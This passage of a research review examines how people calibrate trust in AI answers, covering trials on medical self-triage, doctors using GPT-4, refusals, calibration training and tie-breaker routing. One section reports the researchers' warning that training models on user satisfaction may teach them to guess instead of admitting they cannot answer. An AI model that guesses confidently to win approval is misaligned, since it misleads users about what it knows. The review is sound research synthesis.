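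Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team asked to mute it immediately.

Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active. They captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every question would go. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost them points.

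In the other part of the game, teams gave an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When one AI had repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion from the other 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues found that strong teams were particularly prone to this. Agreement from an AI made them more confident in a wrong answer they might otherwise have reconsidered.

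The players were not novices at trivia. To decide to mute a teammate, a player has to notice that the teammate keeps making mistakes, which is easier when a moderator announces the right answers. She does not have to notice that a particular question is beyond her.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment on grammar, travel and questions about pictures. People who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were more likely to delegate to it, especially on grammar. General trust in automation also predicted delegation, but familiarity with AI did not reliably predict it. People therefore act on their view of the AI, but this finding does not show whether they also consider their own ability.

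### Choosing a level of care

Someone with a worrying symptom must decide whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor less urgently or manage at home. Researchers call this escalation decision self-triage, and most people make it without medical training.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people chose a level of care for medical cases before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. The table shows the share of correct choices, grouped by the level of care each case needed.

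| Appropriate care | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Non-emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada improved people's choices overall, but ChatGPT did not. The increases for emergencies were not statistically reliable with either tool, though they look large. ChatGPT's clearest effect was that people recognised even fewer of the cases that could be managed at home.

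Before using either tool, people wanted professional care for most complaints that did not need it, and failed to recognise about a third of the emergencies. Both count as errors in the trial, but missing an emergency is usually worse. Suppose an unnecessary appointment loses 1 point and staying at home when care is needed loses 10. If r is the chance that care is needed, seeking it is better when 10r is greater than 1 − r, so when r is above about 9%. A person who can't tell how serious a symptom is should therefore usually see someone. Some of the choices marked wrong may have been sensible caution, and the trial's accuracy figures don't distinguish that from a mistaken belief that the problem was serious.

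People also changed their minds less than you might expect from the film experiments. When they had chosen correctly and Ada gave wrong advice, they kept their choice in 21 of 29 cases. When they had chosen wrongly and Ada gave correct advice, they switched to the correct choice in only 63 of 170 cases. Most people have views about which symptoms need a doctor, so unlike most of the film participants, they can compare the advice with their own judgment.

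A language model is not necessarily a much better judge than the person asking. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of self-triage studies, gives average accuracies of 47% to 62% for laypeople and 58% to 70% for language models. Results for apps ranged from 26% to 88%. These figures come from different studies with different cases, so comparisons between them are rough. But they suggest that asking a chatbot a medical question can improve on a person's own judgment much less than asking a doctor would.

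It is harder to establish what people do after a real consultation with a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, covers ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on what people said about their views and use of chatbots. In some experiments, people intended to follow a chatbot's advice less closely than a doctor's. They were also less inclined to seek care when researchers described the doctor as using AI for the diagnosis. The review notes that this evidence is largely about intentions, not observed behaviour. Records from a deployed service would be better evidence if they showed how often users asked for a human and whether they did so on the questions that the chatbot got wrong.

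### Doctors using language models

Doctors are experts on many of the questions they put to an AI and novices on others. Barone and colleagues review several trials of doctors working with language models on written cases. In one, 50 physicians diagnosed cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better.

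In another trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes to each case. Barone and colleagues note that the extra time could reflect useful thought or checking the model's output. In a study of 20 clinicians and 302 published cases, the clinicians' lists of ten possible diagnoses included the correct one 51.7% of the time when they used AMIE, a medical AI system, and 44.4% of the time when they used ordinary search tools. The study did not directly evaluate whether they understood AMIE's limits.

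The scores in these trials measure how good the doctors' answers were, but not whether the doctors knew when to refer a case. They also don't separate junior doctors from senior ones. A trial that gave both groups the same wrong advice and recorded their confidence and referrals would show whether experience helps doctors notice the error or only makes them more confident in their answers. Barone and colleagues argue for measuring harmful changes of decision, in which a doctor abandons a sound plan after reading the model's answer. An average score can hide these changes if the model also corrects other mistakes.

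### Experts outside their field

A surgeon is unlikely to think she understands tax law, but she might overrate her grasp of a neighbouring branch of medicine. Mars (2026) argues in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that experts are especially vulnerable to error on problems that resemble those in their own field but have different causes. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data.

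Mars argues that experts can misjudge problems just outside their field without noticing. Long practice teaches them to recognise patterns quickly and trust the result, which serves them well inside their field. A problem in a neighbouring field may share its vocabulary and outward form, so the expert recognises a familiar pattern and feels just as sure, where a novice would feel unsure and slow down. Careful thought may not help, because she reasons with her own field's models and can end up building a better justification for the wrong answer. Mars expects the error to be worse when people press the expert for an immediate judgment and when she learns the outcome late or never.

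If the theory applies to displayed reasoning, it would predict that knowing some chemistry can mislead a reader. Someone who has studied simple substitution reactions might recognise every step of the AI's argument for the ether and approve it with more confidence than someone who has studied no chemistry.

Mars makes the stronger prediction that proven experts will do worse than complete novices on such problems. Some of the evidence cited for the theory does not support a claim that strong. Surgeons recommend operations more often than internists do for identical cases, which shows that specialists favour their own methods, but both groups were judging cases within medicine. Glenberg and Epstein's finding that trained readers misjudged their own understanding fits the theory, but the texts were within the readers' fields, so the study did not test what happens at the boundary of those fields.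 A direct test would give experts and novices the same AI answers, some from the experts' own field and some from a neighbouring one, and let everyone decline to judge.

### When the AI declines to answer

An AI system can also reply that it cannot answer a question, which leaves the user to decide where to go next. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 adults in the United States to each rate 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct, some were plausible but false, and for most participants two or four were refusals. Some refusals gave a reason, such as a lack of relevant information.

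On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.2 for refusals without a reason. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they had some doubt about them but still preferred them to refusals. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but the rise to 1.4 when there were four could have been due to chance. Seeing the system refuse some questions did not lead people to rate its other answers as more accurate. They seem to have treated each refusal as a failure on one question, not as a sign that the system was selective.

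Participants were more favourable to refusals in principle. After the 18 replies, they rated the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information 4.1 out of 5 on average. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a person can approve of a refusal and still be dissatisfied at having no answer. Being satisfied with a false answer also had no consequences for participants, since nobody had to act on one. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on satisfaction ratings may teach the models to guess.

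People who scored higher on a short questionnaire about disliking uncertainty distinguished less sharply between correct and false answers. They also rated the system that never refused to answer better overall. If the same holds outside the experiment, the people most drawn to a system that always answers are somewhat worse at noticing when it is wrong.

Participants could only rate the replies, so the study doesn't show whether people turn to a doctor, a search engine or another chatbot after a refusal.

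### What people report about themselves

For *Cognitive offloading and metacognitive calibration in generative AI-mediated doctoral learning*, Gao and Zhang (2026) interviewed 28 doctoral students at six Chinese universities about using AI in their research. Twelve also supplied a total of 42 examples of their AI use, such as outlines and suggested methods, and explained which parts they had accepted, rejected or later found faulty.

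Gao and Zhang describe a "calibration crisis" in which students mistook recognising an idea for understanding it, or a coherent argument for a justified one. Students were most at risk when the AI produced a framework or method before they knew enough to assess it. They recovered by checking sources, explaining the material to themselves, adapting it to their own project and looking for counterarguments. This is consistent with the experiments on explanation, in which people discovered gaps in their understanding when they had to write out an explanation.

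Interviews can show how a student came to doubt an AI's answer, but they are weak evidence of how often students fail to doubt one. A student who accepted a faulty method and never found out has no mistake to report, and she may sincerely describe herself as a careful checker. Even large surveys have this weakness, because the people who most overrate their judgment may also report the fewest problems.

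The examples of AI use helped students recall particular decisions, but the students volunteered them, and only an independent expert could have identified the faults they missed. Gao and Zhang also sought out students who reported uncertainty about AI outputs, and they say they did not use the examples to estimate how common any behaviour was. Doctoral students have supervisors who question their methods, and they must defend their work. Some of their doubts may have come from those checks, which someone reading an AI's answer alone does not have.

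## Trials of training, feedback and automatic routing

The doctoral students whom Gao and Zhang interviewed had supervisors to question them. Most people reading an AI's answer have no one to do this, so researchers have tried to provide the questioning through training, feedback or interface design. These remedies can change people's average confidence, how well that confidence tracks whether they are right, the accuracy of their verdicts, or how often they withhold a verdict or refer the case to someone else. One of these can change without the others, so a person who gets better at the task may still never refer a case.

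### A tutorial for people who overrate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, asked whether people who overrate themselves make poor use of AI advice, and whether a tutorial can correct them. Their 249 online participants answered logic questions, each with a short passage and four options. In one passage, a physician notes that doctors in one country prescribe far less ulcer medicine than doctors in two similar countries, and concludes that people there get fewer ulcers. Participants had to choose the fact that most strengthens this argument. The correct answer is that someone with an ulcer is as likely to get a prescription there as in the other two countries.

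For each question, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's choice and could then change their own. They answered six questions, then four, then another six. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six, so anyone who always copied it would have scored 67% on those sets. After each set of six, participants guessed how many they had got right with the AI's help. They earned £0.10 for every right answer.

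For about half the participants, the four questions in the middle were a tutorial. After each question they saw the correct answer, and if they had answered wrong, they also saw the researchers' explanation of why that answer was right and theirs was wrong. The AI was wrong on two of the four, so the tutorial showed them the AI's mistakes as well as their own. The other participants answered the same questions without learning the correct answers.

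The table shows results from the first six questions, before the tutorial, for people who guessed too low, exactly right or too high.

| | Underestimated | Guessed exactly | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Adopted the AI's right answer when their own was wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

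The 101 people who overestimated themselves followed the AI least, and the researchers concluded that overrating oneself leads people to rely on AI too little. But the comparison can't show which causes which. Suppose two people both guess that they got four right. One accepts the AI's good advice and gets four, so she counts as accurate. The other gets two because she rejects the advice, so she counts as an overestimator. This repeats the double dipping of the Dunning–Kruger studies, because the score that sorts people into groups already reflects how they used the AI. The overestimators were also the worst at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, so too much trust in themselves can't fully explain their choices.

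Among the 87 people who had the tutorial and had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The next table shows how they answered before and after.

| | 37 underestimators, before | After | 50 overestimators, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Adopted the AI's right answer when their own was wrong | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
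| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

The underestimators got reliably worse. The overestimators seemed to improve, but none of their gains met the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing four hypotheses. They suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators too ready to overrule the AI by showing them that they were better than they had thought and that the AI made mistakes.

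Regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern without any tutorial, because people who scored higher than they guessed on six questions were probably lucky, and those who scored lower were probably unlucky. The underestimators fell from about 4.4 right answers to 3.3, while the overestimators rose from 2.8 to 3.1, so the two groups ended with similar scores. Regression to the mean could also explain why the errors in people's guesses shrank, because the researchers had left out everyone whose first guess was exact, and people selected for guessing badly will usually guess better next time.

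A better test would compare overestimators who had the tutorial with overestimators who did not, and do the same for underestimators. The researchers report this comparison only for all participants together, and it showed no significant difference in accuracy or use of the AI on the second set of questions. They also report that changes in self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in accuracy among overestimators. But they defined self-assessment as the guess minus the score, so every extra right answer lowers it automatically.

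Half the participants also saw highlighting on the phrases that had most influenced the AI's choice. The highlighting did not reliably improve their self-estimates or their use of the advice, and only 28% of those who saw it rated it helpful or very helpful.

### Practice at finding the AI's faults

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested whether practising on an AI's mistakes helps people judge its answers. The 234 participants had to decide whether hotel reviews came from real guests. The AI gave a verdict on each review and highlighted the ten words that had counted most towards it. It was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

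Between two sets of ten reviews, 177 of the participants did eight debugging exercises. They corrected the highlighting, said whether the AI's verdict was right, and then saw what they had missed. Afterwards their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they adopted the AI's answer 30% of the time, down from 38%.

The exercises may have given people a misleading sample. The AI was wrong on half of them but on only one in five of the other reviews, so anyone who always copied it on those would have scored 80%. Participants already believed that it got about six in ten right, and the exercises did not correct this underestimate. The researchers also tried the exercises in different orders. Reliance fell most clearly among people who saw the AI's failures first, although the differences between orders could have been due to chance.

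The exercises may not have caused the drop. Changes in the debugging groups did not differ reliably from those in the group without exercises, and people may have tired during a session that took 51 minutes on average. Even so, participants rated the exercises as demanding a lot of thought and effort.

### Imagining an error, betting and feedback on confidence

People who know their average score still have to decide which answers to doubt. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to make people's confidence in individual answers more accurate in *Are You Really Sure?*. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, then predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

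In one experiment, 241 people made 20 predictions without AI. Before stating their confidence, some had to name the facts that favoured the opposite prediction and the most likely reason if they were wrong. Others could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth a dollar. A feedback group first made 20 practice predictions. After each one, they learned whether it was right and whether their confidence had matched the result. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. A control group had no help.

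All three remedies led to more accurate predictions than the control condition. Imagining an error and getting feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. Ma and colleagues suspect that the coins were worth too little to matter.

The betting rule may also be at fault. If a person is right with probability p, a bet of b coins earns b(2p − 1) coins on average. This is above zero whenever p is above a half, and on a two-way question p never has to be below a half, because she can switch her answer. Someone who is 55% sure and someone who is 95% sure should therefore both bet all ten coins if they want the most money on average, so the payment gave them little reason to distinguish between these levels of confidence.

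The improvement in calibration is also less informative than it looks, because an overconfident person can become better calibrated just by getting more answers right. Ma and colleagues did not report sensitivity. They did count confident errors and hesitant right answers, which are closer to a measure of sensitivity, and found no reliable differences between the groups.

People found imagining an error more complex and more mentally demanding than the other conditions, and tended to like it less. The control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people who imagined errors or got feedback did, although it was the least accurate. So asking people whether they need help with their confidence would be a poor way to find those who do.

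In a further experiment, 117 people made predictions, saw an AI's prediction with its confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 75% of the time. About half the participants had first gone through the feedback session. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. They were less often wrong when the AI was right, but they accepted its wrong predictions as often as the control group did. They made more errors than the control group when the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right, because the success of following the more confident party depends on how well each party's confidence matches its accuracy.

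Practice probably explains part of the gain. The feedback group had made 20 extra predictions and seen the answers, and they were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice. Reading the advice did not reliably raise that figure. When people's first answers differed from the AI's, their final accuracy was not reliably higher with feedback than without it.

Most adults know something about what jobs pay, so when they imagine being wrong, they can think of a reason. A novice may be unable to do this. The chemistry reader in the first section has never heard that crowding matters, so she might try to imagine why the ether answer is wrong, think of nothing, and even find that reassuring.

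### Feedback on how people use an assistant

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave people feedback on how they had used an AI. The 704 participants practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. During practice, 558 of them could consult an AI assistant, which gave guidance by default and the complete answer only on request.

After each practice problem, some of these people received a short note written by a language model. It described what they had asked the assistant for, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about the way they worked. Others earned 10 points for a right answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result and 1 if they had asked for the answer. Some had both the notes and the points.

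People who received the notes asked for the complete answer on a smaller share of problems, by about 5 percentage points. Among people without the points scheme, that share fell from 18% to 13%. People who received the notes also scored about 5 points higher when they later worked unaided, though the 95% interval runs from just below zero to almost 11. The points scheme made people use the assistant less, but it did not reliably reduce requests for complete answers or improve later scores.

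The notes did not measurably improve people's judgment of themselves. Participants predicted their scores before the final test, and all five groups underestimated them, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 questions out of six. Average sensitivity ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 across the groups. The differences between groups on both measures could easily have been due to chance. But the measure of sensitivity was rough, since it used only six confidence ratings per person and left out the 303 people who got every question right or every question wrong, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

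Maier and colleagues had also instructed the model never to comment on whether a person's work was correct. Participants saw the right answers separately. They could learn from the notes that they were relying on the assistant, but not which of their answers to doubt.

People who said at the start that they were less confident with fractions asked for complete answers more often, and they did worse on the unaided test. These requests were a form of escalation, and they followed a partly accurate sense of their own limits. Teachers have good reason to discourage such requests because pupils learn by doing the working, but someone who has to settle a question beyond her ability may be right to ask for the answer. The trial measured learning with an assistant that the researchers had checked for accuracy, so it provides no evidence about false acceptance.

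### Making people think before they see the advice

A designer can also force people to deliberate without giving them feedback. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that showed people the AI's advice only when they asked for it, after they had given their own answer, or after a wait. These designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, according to He and colleagues. Ma and colleagues report that earlier research on such designs also found that they made people think more carefully but gave them a worse experience.

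In 2025, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested three ways of altering a language model's advice to improve how people use it. Their 400 participants worked on law school logic questions and on estimating quantities from pictures. They answered alone, saw advice altered in one of the three ways, and answered again. The alterations made people accept less wrong advice, but that doesn't prove better judgment, since someone could do the same by rejecting all advice. People generally did not get better at using the advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. In some settings, they became more confident after choosing wrongly whether to rely on the model.

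Deliberation, like the money in Shaw and Nave's experiment, can do little for a person who lacks the knowledge to find the mistake. The tutorial, debugging and income experiments already made everyone, including the control groups, give a first answer before seeing the AI's, and people still used the advice badly.

### Independent verdicts and a second person

The remedies so far require people to improve their own judgment. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an arrangement in which people don't have to judge the AI's answer or their own competence. A person and an AI each answer a question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers, also without seeing the AI's answer, and settles the matter.

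Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. For questions with two possible answers, the chance that the final answer is right is

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah.

The chance that the first person and the AI are both right is ha. The chance that both people are right and the AI is wrong is h²(1 − a), and the chance that the AI and the second person are right and the first person is wrong is (1 − h)ah. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, these chances add up to 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%. The arrangement is then more accurate than either a person or the AI alone, and 38% of the questions need a second person.

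The formula assumes that both people are equally accurate on average and that their mistakes are independent of the AI's and of each other's. The final answer is worse than the AI's when both people are wrong and outvote a right AI, and better when both are right and outvote a wrong one. The arrangement therefore beats the AI alone only if h²(1 − a) is greater than a(1 − h)². If the AI is right 80% of the time, each person must be right more than two-thirds of the time, and if the AI is right 95% of the time, that threshold rises to about 81%. Two novices who are guessing would lower accuracy from 80% with the AI alone to 65%.

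Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe it as an idealised setting in which neither the person nor the AI has access to the other's output. Hiding the output is not always enough, because the same question can mislead both. In both columns of the next table, people answer 70% of the questions correctly and the AI answers 80% correctly, but in the last column people tend to get the same questions wrong as the AI.

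| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| People right when the AI is right | 70% | 80% |
| People right when the AI is wrong | 70% | 30% |
| Questions that need a second person | 38% | 22% |
| Final answers that are right | 82.6% | 78.6% |
| Wrong AI answers that stand | 51% | 91% |
| Final answers that are right if an expert settles disagreements | 92.1% | 84.9% |

The bottom row assumes the expert is right 95% of the time. When mistakes are shared, the arrangement does slightly worse than the AI alone, and nearly all of the AI's errors get through. On the chemistry question, most people without training would overlook the crowding, so a second novice would add little protection. An expert improves the result in both columns, because a disagreement means somebody is wrong even when nobody feels any doubt. But the expert never sees the errors on which the person and the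 AI agree.

Berger and colleagues simulated the arrangement by calculating what pairs of people would have decided with the AI, using over 41,000 human judgments on 3,220 cases from ten earlier datasets, including skin lesions, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. In all ten datasets, the arrangement did better than people who received AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

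In some datasets, the AI had also explained its advice. The arrangement beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, did about as well in two and did worse in three. Those three all came from a dataset of hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51% of the time, which is about chance. The formula predicts this kind of failure.

The arrangement did better because it accepted more of the AI's answers, including its wrong ones. Compared with people who received advice, it was right about 10 percentage points more often when the AI was right and about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. People therefore tended to fail on the same cases as the AI.

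The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains were larger than the losses. For every 100 cases, the figures imply about eight more right answers where the AI was right and just under three fewer where it was wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the advantage disappears. A hospital or laboratory that mainly wants to catch AI errors might do better with advised experts, even though the tie-breaker arrangement gets more cases right overall.

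### Routing by measured confidence

Software can also decide who answers each question. In a study by Fügener and colleagues, the AI passed people the pictures on which its confidence was lowest. This kind of routing does not require people to know their limits, but it works only if they are likely to do better than the AI on the questions they receive. Novices would not be likely to do better on chemistry questions where the AI's answers are doubtful.

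The person's confidence can serve as the signal instead, but that helped Fügener and colleagues' participants much less, because they were often certain of wrong answers. Ma and colleagues had earlier estimated from data how likely each person and the AI were to be right on each case, and adapted the screen to those estimates. Some users doubted the estimates, which made the approach less effective. A router that acts directly on the estimates avoids this problem, but it takes the decision away from the person.

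Campagner and colleagues review research on systems that learn when to defer to a person. They cite a proof that finding the best way to divide cases between the AI and the person is computationally infeasible in general. They also note that under deferral only one party produces the final judgment on each case. An error that the AI makes with high confidence therefore reaches the user without review. Having an expert also judge a random sample of the confident answers would show how often this happens.

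### Qualifying questions with known answers

An organisation can also test people before it relies on their verdicts, by giving them AI answers that experts have already marked and letting only those who judge these well go on to new ones. Ma and colleagues recommend a similar test phase to find out whether people's confidence is reliable before they start work with an AI. According to He and colleagues, Ujwal Gadiraju and other researchers have used people's self-assessments to select online workers. None of these researchers tested whether such screening reduces false acceptance.

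The test has to include enough wrong answers, because if nine of ten answers are right, a person who accepts everything scores 90%. Suppose half the answers are wrong and the pass mark is eight correct verdicts out of ten. A person who guesses passes about 5% of the time, but a person who is right on 80% of such questions passes only 68% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, the guesser passes about 6% of the time and the competent person about 91%.

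A qualifying score measures how well a person does on a kind of question, but she may still be wrong about a particular one. The score can also mislead if the new questions are harder than the test or come from a neighbouring field, as in Mars's argument about experts. Nobody can write a qualifying test for questions that no available expert can settle.

### What each remedy changed

The table also covers remedies from earlier sections, namely money at stake, money with feedback, displays or arguments on both sides, and warnings that a topic is complex or controversial. "Not measured" means no trial described here tested the remedy's effect on that outcome. "Unclear" means people rated their confidence but the results do not establish the remedy's effect.

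| Remedy | Average confidence or self-estimate | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Withholding or escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial on one's own errors | Self-estimates closer to scores, perhaps through regression | Not measured | No reliable change | Not measured |
| Debugging exercises | Estimates of own score no better | Not measured | Fell from 67% to 63%, perhaps for other reasons | Not measured |
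| Imagining an error | Confidence closer to accuracy | Not measured | Higher | Not measured |
| Betting on answers | Confidence no closer to accuracy | Not measured | Higher | Not measured |
| Feedback on calibration | Confidence closer to accuracy | Not measured | Higher, partly through practice | Not measured |
| Notes on use of the assistant | No reliable change | No reliable change | Unaided scores about 5 points higher | Fewer requests for the AI's complete answer |
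| Points for asking for less help | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change | Less use of the assistant |
| Forced deliberation | Not measured | Not measured | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Not measured |
| Altered advice (2025) | Unclear | Not measured | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but generally no better use of advice | Not measured |
| Money at stake | Little change with AI advice | Not measured | 5 to 7 points higher with AI advice | Withholding about 6 points higher with AI advice in two of three studies |
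| Money with feedback | Unclear | Unclear | 12 to 15 points higher with the chatbot | Not measured |
| Display of arguments for and against an answer | Not measured | Not measured | 60% against 53%, possibly chance | Not measured |
| Arguments for both answers before questioning the AI | Less confidence in the AI's answer | Not measured | 73% against 69%, possibly chance | Not measured |
| Warnings of complexity or controversy | Mixed results | Not measured | Not measured | Mixed results, and only for stated wishes |
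| Rule for delegating doubtful pictures | Unclear | Unclear | About 2 points higher | Delegation up from 13% to 34% |
| AI passes on its doubtful cases | Not measured | Not measured | Up from 77% to 87% in simulated pairs | Automatic |
| Independent verdicts with a tie-breaker | Not measured | Not measured | About 4.5 points above people with AI advice, in recombined data | Automatic, in 22% to 49% of cases |
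| Qualifying questions | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
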